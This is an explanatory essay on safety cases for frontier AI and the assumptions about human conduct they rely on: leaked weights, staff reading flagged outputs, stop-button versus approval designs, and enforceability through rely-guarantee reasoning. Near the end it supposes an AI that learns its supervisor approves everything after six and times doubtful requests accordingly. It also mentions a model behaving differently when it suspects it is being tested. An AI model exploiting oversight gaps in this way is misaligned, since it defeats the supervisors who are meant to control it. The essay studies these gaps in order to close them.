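# Which assumptions about human conduct an AI safety argument may rely on

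## What a safety argument assumes about people

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from evidence and assumptions to the claim that an AI system will not cause a stated harm. The companies that build the most capable AI models make such arguments when they decide to release one, often without spelling them out. Most of the reasoning concerns what the model can do and how it behaves when testers try to make it misbehave, but some of it concerns people. The argument depends on engineers switching on the safety filters, managers keeping them on when money is short, and nobody stealing a copy of the model. A conduct assumption is a premise about what some person or group will or will not do. If a conduct assumption is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, although the harm may still not occur.

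### The safety case

A safety case is a developer's structured, written argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the aviation, rail, petrochemical and defence industries later adopted them. Many of these industries had previously assured safety by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave firms little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

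*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case could look like for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In their account, it has four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments break that down into smaller claims that together imply the system meets the definition. The evidence supports the smaller claims, and the scope is the range of conditions under which the case is meant to hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reader should assume the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

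In their own sketch of a safety case, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope includes a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and an AI assistant that watches for violations of the usage policy and passes suspected ones to a member of staff. They also allow a margin for a year of better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Readers can easily overlook the member of staff, but the monitoring is a safeguard only if someone opens the flagged messages.

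The idea spread quickly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the definition into the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, two international documents on AI risk and research priorities. They also find safety cases in the safety frameworks of the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coming from the older field of safety engineering, they object that AI safety cases argue mostly about the moment of release, and in effect call a system safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft stayed in the air. A case without that history risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps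 a decision already made.

The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, describe the safety case as a living document for the developer to update after release. Taking the criticism seriously still adds to the list of assumptions about conduct. A case written for release day records who was doing what that day. Staff leave and budgets change, so a case meant to hold for two years includes a claim about how people will behave over that time.

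### Every guarantee has an "if" in front of it

What a safety argument delivers, when it succeeds, is a guarantee of this form: if these conditions hold, this harm will not occur. With conditions A₁ to Aₙ and harm H, that is

(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → not H.

In a probabilistic argument "not H" becomes "the probability of H stays below a threshold", and the shape is otherwise the same.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an argument an inability argument if it claims that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on servers that nobody monitors. This is the best candidate for an unconditional guarantee, but two of its steps are partly claims about what people outside the company will manage to do. One is that the model will stay too weak while it learns or while people modify it during the period of use. The other is that the red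 team (testers whom the developer asks to attack the system) can compete with users at finding harmful strategies.

Safety arguments for stronger models depend on more conditions. Clymer and colleagues include a separate step in which the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, and both examples they give when introducing this step concern human conduct. One is that the model weights, the numbers fixed by training, are secure from human actors. The other is that companies with permission to train the model further will follow the terms of service. To test security, they suggest having outside auditors attack the developer's defences. It is harder to see how an auditor could test whether a customer will act in good faith in the future.

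The main claim of a safety argument can also depend on a condition it doesn't state. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and whose safeguards have to hold that risk below a threshold. One central claim is that if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the assistant will not push risk above the threshold through such misuse. The top-level claim omits the condition about procedures. The case connects the two by claiming that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month and that the safeguards will remain or improve for as long as the assistant is available.

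The argument is valid, since Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. But the conclusion now depends on P, and the evidence for P is thin. Two of the three items cite the developer's own written policies, and the third is a judgement that no outsider "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". The technical side of the same case is supported by paid red-teamers, curves that relate hours of effort to harmful requests fulfilled, and simulations of a sudden collapse of the safeguards. This imbalance does no harm in a worked illustration, but in a real case the conclusion would rest on the least examined part of the argument.

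### Premise, limit, estimate

Suppose a developer writes, "We assume that nobody uses the model for medical diagnosis." This could be a premise, so that the conclusion fails if somebody does. It could be a limit on the argument's scope, so that the developer is claiming nothing about medical use. Or it could be an estimate that such use is unlikely, which the developer could express as a probability. Often, some readers will take the sentence in a different sense from the one the developer intended.

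Engineers commonly draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language with separate symbols for premises and limits. A limit goes in a context element, which sets out background and scope. A premise goes in an assumption element, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of such diagrams, describes as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement accepted as true". Buhl and colleagues put both under scope, alongside time limits, which is convenient for a reader who wants everything in one list. However, a premise needs support from somewhere, while a limit needs no support but reduces what the safety case covers.

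A developer cannot remove forbidden use from a safety argument just by declaring a limit on how the system may be used. If the top claim is that the system will not cause a certain harm in the world, harm caused through forbidden use still counts against that claim. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may have to address how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. If it does, the limit is again a premise about what users do.

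Estimates raise a different difficulty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, set out two ways to treat an assumption A that someone has attached to a goal G. One can keep the condition visible and pass the claim "G given A" up through the argument, where it gathers further conditions on the way. Or one can fold in one's confidence in A and obtain a figure for G alone. They use a calculus that tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, but ordinary probability has the same structure:

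P(G) = P(G | A) · P(A) + P(G | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose tests support a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe as long as the model's weights stay private. That just meets the 0.1 per cent risk threshold that Clymer and colleagues offer as an example. If the weights leak, the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to 90 per cent, and the developer puts the chance of a leak at 5 per cent. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 99.4 per cent. The risk is now about 0.6 per cent, six times the threshold, and most of it comes from the possibility of a leak, which no test of the model measures.

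So the same evidence is enough for the conditional claim but not for the unconditional one. The 95 per cent figure also needs a basis. In the calculus that Herd and colleagues use, an opinion with no observations behind it has zero belief, zero disbelief and full uncertainty, and its expected value is the starting figure that the analyst entered, commonly 0.5. A company may have years of records about its own staff but none about strangers, in which case the formula's result for strangers is just the analyst's guess.

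Estimates can also contain false but harmless assumptions about conduct. To calculate how much an AI assistant adds to the risk, Clymer and colleagues assume in their 2025 example that attempts at misuse arrive evenly through the year, and that novices facing safeguards make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without them. They say that some of their six assumptions "are false" but that all "can be made conservative", meaning that the developer can choose them so as to overstate the danger. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, borrow the term "felicitous falsehoods" for such simplifications, and would have the developer show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. Whether a simplification is acceptable therefore depends on the direction of its error. The assumption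 that the weights stay private is not acceptable as a simplification, because if it is false, the estimate understates the danger.

### One company and its assumptions

A hypothetical company offers a capable model through an online interface, where customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back. The company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also filters inputs and outputs, checks who its customers are, and employs people to look at suspicious accounts. It claims that the model will not enable a large attack. The company is the operator because it holds and runs the system and also makes the argument for its safety.

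Many safeguards depend on the operator keeping the weights to itself. Anyone else who has the weights can run the model on other hardware, without the operator's filters and account checks, and can alter it by further training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) justifies security measures around the weights on the grounds that many other protections against misuse may fail once an attacker has the weights.

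Sorted by whose conduct they concern, the operator's assumptions look like this.

| Whose conduct | What the operator assumes | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They configure the filters correctly, and they read and act on what the filters flag | The safeguards in the argument are not the ones in use |
| Later management | It keeps the safeguards, goes on testing them, and restricts access if the risk rises | The evidence describes a set-up that the company has dropped |
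| Users | They do not find and share a way round the safeguards faster than the operator can close it | A novice gets the help that the filters should have blocked |
| Thieves | They do not obtain the weights, with or without an insider's help | A copy runs where the operator has no safeguards |
| Rival developers | They do not train a model of their own on this one's outputs (distillation) and offer it unprotected | Part of the ability gets out although the weights never moved |
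| Anyone who might simulate the model | Nobody gives the model reason to believe that it is probably inside a simulation, and so to act differently | Behaviour under test stops being a guide to behaviour in use |

Whether the row on rival developers belongs in the table depends on how the operator words its claim. "Our model will not enable a large attack" might not cover a competitor's imitation of the model, but a member of the public who hears that the technology is safe would probably assume that imitations are covered.

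Outsiders often cannot see which assumptions a developer is making. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because the framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but left readers to look for them in other papers. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently share safety cases for their models with business customers, so a firm that builds a product on a model may not know which conditions its own conduct has to meet.

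The operator can do more to enforce some of the table's assumptions than others. It pays its staff and can close a customer's account, but it has no such leverage over an unknown thief, let alone someone who might one day run a simulation. Someone with the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and of removing assumptions from the argument for its safety, would want fewer assumptions in the table. Others might accept any assumption whose breach the operator can prevent, or can detect and reverse in time.

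Researchers also disagree about who should judge a safety argument. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer checks, among other things, whether its assumptions are reasonable, and a board or regulator decides. Clymer and colleagues would add a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases. They point to the "risk owner" of conventional safety engineering, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the example, the risk owner could well be the company itself, whose future conduct is the subject of the first two rows of the table.

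## Removing an assumption instead of defending it

A company that relies on nobody stealing a file can guard the file better, or it can make the file of little use to a thief. Security specialists have tried to make theft useless since at least the 1880s, and some AI researchers think safety arguments should take the same approach.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to post the ants to. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote down. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. He also cites a student on a security course who collected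 her car after a service by giving only her last name. The dealership assumed that only the owner would ask for the car. Most customers would welcome that assumption because it saves them trouble.

Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. One suggested a better distinction, that engineers mostly study unintended failures, such as a flood softening the ground under a building, while security specialists study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Either way, Schneier's essay is mainly about noticing the weakness, and less about what the dealership should do next.

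*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* is a 2017 fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, Coral, a computer security professional, divides the security mindset into two halves. The easier half, which she calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Coral sees a system's security as resting on a safety argument, which she calls a "safety-story", and she wants it to contain as few assumptions as possible.

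### The password file

Coral's main example is a computer that checks passwords against a stored list. An ordinary paranoid imagines someone reading the list and puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. The safety argument now relies on the assumption that no attacker will get past the protection. Amber suggests encrypting the list, but the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be somewhere on the machine. The argument then relies on the assumption that nobody will find both the list and the key.

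Coral asks why Amber doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given key. If the seven searches were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly gets all seven at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such a way exists, the risk is about 5 per cent, however many keys Amber hides. The code that hides the fourth key might even contain the flaw that lets the attacker in.

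In Coral's design, the computer stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file finds only hashes, and typing in a hash doesn't work because the computer hashes it again. Coral's argument therefore no longer needs to assume that nobody reads the file.

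That is slightly too generous to hashing, as figures from elsewhere in the dialogue help to show. Coral writes down two beliefs: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which gives an attacker about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) equally likely possibilities to try, and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. A trillion guesses would cover less than a thousandth of the possibilities. She then breaks the second belief into three: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these limits allow about 800 billion guesses, which is within her figure of a trillion.

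However, the one-second delay only slows down people who use the login screen. A thief with the file can hash guesses on private hardware and look for a match. At ten billion guesses a second, trying all 2⁵⁰ possibilities takes about 31 hours. Hashing replaces "nobody reads the file" with "nobody reads the file, or the passwords are strong enough to survive offline guessing". This premise is weaker, and so safer to rely on, but it still includes a claim about how users choose passwords. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function turns out to be broken, and would add a random string (a salt) to each password before hashing it, which makes ready-made tables of common passwords useless.

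Breaking down the claim "No attacker can make a trillion guesses" is also useful for examining conduct assumptions. Two of the three statements behind it are guesses about a stranger's patience and budget, even though the claim sounds like a fact about the system. Coral wants people to keep going until they reach neutral facts, stated without words such as "enough" or "succeeds" that assume what they hope will happen. By her standard, nobody can check the assumption that "staff configure the filters correctly" until someone writes down which settings count as correct, who sets them and what happens when the software changes.

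### Replies that go nowhere

An assumption about conduct can also do damage when there is no secret to guard. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives an example in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often used donotreply@donotreply.com as the sender's address, although they didn't own that domain. Someone registered it and began to receive everything sent there. Some of the messages were automatic notices of failed delivery with the original email attached, and those originals included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

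One of Felten's readers suggested that the companies had assumed people wouldn't reply to a "do not reply" address. People reply anyway, and mail software delivers the replies whatever the address means in English. Felten objects to relying on companies to work out that some of the mail arriving at the domain could be dangerous, because only the clever ones would think of it. He thinks companies should stop sending mail to a domain they don't control, even if nobody can say what harm would come of it.

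The MIRI dialogue uses the same story to distinguish its two ways of thinking. An ordinary paranoid asks how likely an attacker is to register the domain, decides that it's unlikely and moves on to something more urgent. Coral wants to avoid having to estimate the likelihood. She would use an address she controls, or keep the original text out of failed-delivery notices. Another of Felten's readers mentioned RFC 2606, an internet standards document that reserves certain domain names so that nobody can register them, which means a company using one doesn't have to predict who might buy it.

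### Waiting for a "yes"

Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue to describe a conversation about AI. He had been discussing how to measure an AI system's rate of improvement, so that a system that made a breakthrough overnight wouldn't do too much thinking without human involvement. The other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it shouldn't be anyone's job to guess. He argued that developers have written the wrong code if their system will hurt them should a certain speed of improvement turn out to be possible. He would have the system suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that it doesn't matter whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. The design still depends on measuring the right thing and on the suspension working, and Yudkowsky accepts that some other mistake could defeat it.

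Yudkowsky then applies the idea to human conduct. Suppose an AI system keeps discovering new methods of working, some of them dangerous. He calls the person in charge of the system the "operator", but this report uses that word for the organisation and "supervisor" for the person. In one design, the system uses each new method immediately, and the supervisor can press a stop button. In the other, the system waits for the supervisor to approve each new method before using it. Yudkowsky prefers approval, because a stop button only helps if the supervisor is present, paying attention and able to press it in time.

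A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. When a dangerous method turns up, let p be the chance that the supervisor is at the desk, r the chance that someone at the desk has time to react before harm follows, and c the chance that a supervisor with time to react sees the danger and presses the button. If the button works, the stop-button design prevents the harm with probability

p · r · c.

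With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the stop button prevents about 68 per cent of the harm. If the system becomes much faster and r falls to 0.1, it prevents less than 9 per cent. In the approval design, the probability of preventing harm is a, the chance that a supervisor who receives a request to use a dangerous method refuses it, and does not depend on p or r. If a is 0.95, the approval design prevents 95 per cent of the harm at any speed, and a supervisor's absence only causes delay. But a supervisor who approves requests too readily might have an a of 0.6, and the design would then prevent less harm than the stop button does at the slower speed.

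| What the safety argument assumes | Stop button | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor is at the desk | Yes | No, because the system waits |
| The supervisor reacts before harm follows | Yes | No |
| The supervisor can tell a dangerous method from a safe one | Yes | Yes |
| The supervisor considers each case | Yes, by watching continuously | Yes, before each approval |
| The control covers everything dangerous | Yes: the button halts all of it | Yes: every dangerous method counts as new and needs approval |
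| Waiting does no harm | No | Yes |
| Nobody removes the control to save time | Yes, though it costs little time | Yes, and the delays are a reason to remove it |

The approval design removes the assumptions about the supervisor's presence and reaction time. It still assumes that the supervisor thinks before answering, but one who has approved two hundred harmless requests may not read the next. It also adds the assumption that waiting is safe, which is reasonable for a system that writes software overnight but less so for one that balances a power grid.

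The last row of the table counts both for and against requiring approval. If the supervisor goes home early, a system with a stop button keeps running, and nobody may notice the absence until something goes wrong. A system that needs approval stops working, so someone notices by morning. But stopping also gives a manager with a deadline a reason to switch off the requirement.

### Older rules about secrecy, defaults and ease of use

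*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains an earlier form of Yudkowsky's preference for approval. It lists eight design principles for computer security, including fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it, instead of granting access unless someone has forbidden it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, who then complain, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in the wrong ones, who don't. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency.

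Yudkowsky's approval step is a "prescript," which the glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper defines as a rule that people must follow before they get access to something. The rule introduces "an opportunity for human judgment" about whether they need access. "Opportunity" is the right word because a rule can make people stop before they get access, but it can't ensure that they think about whether they need it.

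Another of their principles, psychological acceptability, is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If the safe way of doing a job is also the quickest, the operator needs to assume much less about its staff's diligence, and it doesn't have to watch them. An approval screen that shows a two-line summary of what will change is more likely to get a considered answer than one that shows forty pages of log files.

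Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set six requirements for a military cipher. The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which the correspondents can change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon shortened this to "The enemy knows the system", as *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, records. A safety argument for such a cipher doesn't need to assume that every soldier who handled the machine and every clerk who copied the manual kept its workings from the enemy. An AI company makes that assumption about its former employees if it counts on attackers not knowing how its filters work.

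Kerckhoffs also required that the cipher be easy to use, with no long list of rules to remember. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, consider this one of three requirements that digital systems have made largely irrelevant. That may be true of enciphering, which machines now do, but it is hard to accept for security as a whole. Saltzer and Schroeder needed much the same principle ninety years after Kerckhoffs, and people still write passwords on sticky notes. Gantmann and Akhawe are more persuasive about the requirement that correspondents can change the key at will, which they think people often forget. A secret is much safer to depend on if its owner can replace it after a theft.

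### An order of preference

Fewer assumptions are not always better. Coral concedes that "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". A design that rests on two independent premises, each 99 per cent likely to be true, is safer than one that rests on a single premise that is 80 per cent likely, because the chance that both premises hold is about 98 per cent. She also accepts extra lines of defence, as long as they don't make the whole harder to understand and the main one is meant to hold without them. But if someone applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, hoping that at least one is good, she expects that an intern at America's National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

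With that limit in mind, the advice suggests an order in which to deal with a conduct assumption:

1. Remove it, by changing the design so that the safety argument no longer needs it.
2. Enforce it, by preventing a breach or catching it in time.
3. Make its failure harmless, or as nearly harmless as possible, by limiting what a breach can lead to.
4. State it openly, so that whoever relies on the argument knows what it depends on.

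This ordering combines ideas from these writers, none of whom gives it in this form, and the boundaries between its steps are not sharp. One could say that password hashing removes the assumption that nobody reads the file, or that it makes reading the file nearly harmless. The operator has removed the assumption if the whole original claim still holds after a breach. If the operator can now claim only that the damage will be small, the assumption remains, but less depends on it.

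The hypothetical company in the previous section assumes in its safety argument that staff promptly read the messages its filters flag. It could remove the need for promptness by holding back every flagged answer until someone clears it. It could enforce prompt reading by tracking the queue and suspending flagged accounts when the queue gets too long. It could limit the damage from a missed message by training the model to give only general answers on the most dangerous subjects. Or it could state in its safety case that it assumes staff read 95 per cent of flagged messages within an hour, and let the reviewer decide whether to believe that.

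Enforcing an assumption ranks below removing it because enforcement relies on assumptions of its own, such as the diligence of the enforcers. It may also just move the problem. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) imagines prison staff who start watching office block 17, so the prisoners who were planning a tunnel there dig it in office block 18 instead.

The main argument against always starting at the top of the list is that it can delay users, slow development and limit what a system can do. If the company's filters wrongly flag 2 per cent of a million messages a day, holding back flagged answers delays 20,000 answers to innocent users. In Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral expects, without offering data, that taking security seriously adds at least 50 per cent or two years, whichever is less, to the development time of a new kind of system. She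 also says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code or keep that many assumptions in their heads. For products that handle no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone, she thinks it is often sensible to fix faults as they appear. That reasoning doesn't apply to an operator that claims its system won't cause a catastrophe, but the operator still has to choose which assumption to spend its time on, and the strangest one on the list may not be the most likely to fail.

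### Whether AI training has an adversary

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* acknowledges that many AI safety researchers doubt whether lessons from security carry over to training an AI. Security specialists face people who look for holes. Training uses gradient descent, an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights in small steps to improve its score. The algorithm has no intent to defeat anyone's plan.

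Critics argue that a defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block hardly any, because attackers give up on what fails and repeat what works. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 times in 100, they say, gradient descent won't adapt to make the method less reliable. They add that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a cipher. For instance, engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. In their view, researchers should aim to avoid creating a hostile system in the first place, a task in which no opponent works against them.

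Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating a hostile system, but he thinks the critics are looking for the wrong thing. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral explains that the danger comes from optimisation, with or without an enemy behind it. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs will not hit one before the end of the universe, even at a billion a second, but a process that searches for unusual results might find one quickly.

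*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to show where such a search would come from. Developers rely on security assumptions when they train an AI, for example that it can't learn a certain undesirable behaviour from its training. If an assumption is false and the AI learns better than people do, it can discover this, or something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off with a worse learner, because they want the AI to behave as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it towards what is true. This conflict exists even though nobody intends harm.

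The essay's best evidence is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations bred less, as one might expect, but others became more cannibalistic. This happened without any intent to thwart Wade, because cannibalism was one of several ways to have few adults and he hadn't ruled it out.

The critics' figure of 99 per cent is hard to assess because it could mean either of two things. If 99 of 100 training runs produce an AI with good values, the developer faces a 1 per cent risk that doesn't grow, as the critics say. If instead every run produces an AI that behaves well in 99 of 100 situations, the remaining situations matter more once the AI is in use, because some users will look for them. The critics accept that users attack AI systems after release. Their argument is about how an AI acquires its values, and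 it doesn't dispute the security mindset for much of what happens afterwards.

The reply also has a gap. A reader of the essay pointed out that false assumptions can do harm even when the system understands nothing, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. The reader added that an intelligent system could notice a false assumption and do nothing about it, or even tell someone. Suppose an AI learns that its supervisor approves everything after six in the evening. That is dangerous only if something leads the AI to use it. Training could do so without any malice. If the AI earns a reward for each approval, it will do better by sending its doubtful requests after six.

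This dispute matters less for assumptions about people than one might expect. Thieves and hostile users are adversaries whatever gradient descent is like. Most staff aren't, but the stop button can fail without anyone's ill will, because the person supervising it is at lunch. The dispute matters most where the AI itself might exploit a human weakness. In the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one reader hopes developers can avoid building powerful adversaries at all, but still wants any detector for them to fail very rarely, because a chance failure could let one develop that would then be hard to correct. Another comment gives what is probably Yudkowsky's answer, that even if such adversaries were easy to avoid, he wouldn't want a safety approach to depend on that being true. To do without that assumption, developers would need a design that stays safe when training has gone wrong,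 which is much harder to build than a password check.

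## What makes an assumption enforceable

An operator that cannot remove a conduct assumption has to ask whether it can enforce it. The answer depends less on how decent the people are than on whether the operator knows who they are and can act in time. As a working definition, a conduct assumption is enforceable when four conditions hold:

1. The people it covers form a known, closed group, so the operator can tell who belongs to it and nobody joins without the operator's agreement.
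2. The operator can prevent a breach, or can at least detect one.
3. If the operator can only detect a breach, it can reverse it before harm follows.
4. All of this stays true for as long as the safety argument claims to hold.

A conduct assumption is uncontrolled if it concerns people whom neither the operator nor anyone helping it, such as a hosting firm or the police, can identify, watch or stop. Many assumptions fall between controlled and uncontrolled. The hypothetical company that sells access to its model can identify its customers by account, though perhaps not by real name. It can close an account in seconds, but it can't take back the answers a customer has already received.

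### Seeing a breach and stopping one

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) defines "enforceable" precisely for software. Its definition assumes a mechanism that observes each of a system's actions just before it happens and can shut the system down if the action would break a rule. Some actions are controllable, meaning the mechanism can stop them in this way. Others are only observable, such as a tick of the clock, which no mechanism can stop.

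A rule is enforceable, in the sense used here, only if every breach results from an action that the enforcement mechanism could have blocked. A rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure is enforceable. The mechanism can't prevent the failure, but it can detect it, count the clock ticks and block logins until enough time has passed. Suppose instead that the system must deliver whatever someone requests within three units of time. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the next tick breaks the rule, and the mechanism can't enforce it because it can't block a tick.

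The company's assumption that staff read every flagged message within an hour resembles the delivery rule, because a log can record late readings but nothing prevents them. The assumption that no flagged answer goes out until a member of staff has read it resembles the login rule, because the company controls when answers are sent. So an operator can sometimes make an assumption enforceable by rewording it around an action the operator controls and building the system to match.

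Basin and colleagues also require that the mechanism never stop a system that is following the rule. This requirement is easy to overlook when the rule is about people, but without it the company could enforce any rule about its customers by turning every customer away.

The working definition is looser than theirs because it also accepts a breach that the operator detects and reverses in time, but the two are closer than they look. Under the login rule, the mechanism detects something it can't prevent and blocks what might follow. An operator that spots a stolen password and cancels it before the thief logs in does much the same. Although the operator hasn't enforced "nobody steals a password" in the strict sense, it has enforced "nobody logs in with a stolen password", which may be enough for the safety argument.

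### Likely, checkable or required by law

An assumption about people's conduct is enforceable if whoever relies on it can make it true, which is different from its being probable. In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people". One of his examples is a pedestrian who walks close enough to strangers that one of them could suddenly stab him. His assumption that they won't is very likely to be true, but he can do almost nothing to make it true. An improbable assumption can also be enforceable. A company's 500 employees are unlikely to all choose long passwords of their own accord, but the company can enforce this with a login page that rejects short ones.

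An assumption is verifiable if somebody can check it. The assumption that someone will read flagged messages within an hour is verifiable, because the log records who was late, but it isn't enforceable. If a copy of the model's weights appears on a public website, anyone can confirm the breach in minutes, but nobody can recall the copies. Checking is most useful to an operator when it happens early enough to change the outcome.

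A legal requirement does not by itself make an assumption enforceable. An AI company's terms of service may forbid customers to train a rival model on the answers they receive. A customer who signs up under a false name from another country can break the terms anyway, leaving the company with a claim against somebody it can't find. The law may well discourage many other customers, which makes the assumption that customers will comply more probable. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, so they are of limited use when it is irreversible. Enforcement also doesn't require a law. A firewall can block an engineer from connecting a particular server to the internet even if no statute forbids the connection.

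### Rely conditions and who meets them

Programmers face a similar problem when several programs use the same memory at once. A proof that a program works usually has the form "if p is true at the start, q is true at the end". If another program can change the memory while the first one is running, any step of the proof may fail. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Cliff Jones proposed rely-guarantee reasoning to deal with this. Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024) describe it as recording how much interference is acceptable.

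The method adds two conditions to the proof. The rely condition r limits what each step of the surroundings may do to the shared memory. The guarantee condition g limits what each step of the program itself may do. Jones writes the result as

{p, r} c {g, q},

which means that if program c starts with p true, and every step of its surroundings satisfies r, then every step of c satisfies g, and q is true if c finishes.

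Suppose two programs share a counter that starts at 0. Each adds 1 to it in a single step, and each needs the counter to be at least 1 when it finishes. This could fail if the other program reset the counter, so each program's rely condition is that nothing else lowers the counter, and its guarantee condition is that it never lowers the counter itself. When the two programs run together, each one's guarantee condition satisfies the other's rely condition.

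Neither program will be the first to lower the counter, so no first breach can set off a second, although the arrangement may look circular. Two colleagues who each promise to check a document once the other has checked it are worse off, because both can keep their promises without anyone checking it.

A third program on the same machine could still reset the counter. The pair therefore has its own rely condition, that nothing outside the pair lowers the counter, and something outside has to guarantee that. Hayes and Jones, in *A Guide to Rely/Guarantee Thinking*, call the approach compositional, meaning that one can reason about the parts separately and then combine the results. Engineers later used the same idea, called assume-guarantee contracts, for parts that different teams or suppliers build. Such a contract requires a component to do G in any surroundings that satisfy A, but doesn't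 constrain it in surroundings that don't.

The same method works for a safety argument. Suppose the company argues that its model can't contact outside computers on its own initiative. This argument's rely condition is that the servers running the model have no outside network access, apart from the one channel that carries customers' text. The hosting team can guarantee this because it controls the machines and can close every other route and watch for changes. If the model can write and run code, the guarantee has to hold against the model as well as careless colleagues.

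Another part of the argument might have the rely condition that nobody anywhere copies the model. The hosting team can guarantee that its own servers won't export the weights, but this narrower condition leaves out anyone who already has a copy or who trains an imitation on the model's answers. Customers can guarantee their own conduct, and governments can to some extent guarantee what happens on their territory, but all these guarantees together still don't cover everybody.

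| Rely condition | Who can guarantee it | What the guarantor relies on in turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model's servers have no outside network access | The hosting team | Only listed staff can change the firewall |
| Only listed staff can change the firewall | The security team | Managers report departures on the day |
| Managers report departures on the day | The personnel department | Payroll records are correct |
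| Nobody anywhere copies the model | No one | |

An operator could draw up such a table for its whole safety argument, and any condition without a name beside it might be an uncontrolled assumption. Naming a hosting team is not enough, because the team's guarantee is itself an assumption about conduct. One can prove from a program's text that it never lowers a counter, but there is no equivalent proof for a team, so the operator needs evidence that the team can keep its guarantee. Naming the team still helps, because the assumption is now about a dozen people the operator employs.

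A rely condition covers every step that the surroundings take, no matter who takes it or how often. If the surroundings consist of many people, a single step by one of them can break the condition.

### How the risk grows with the group

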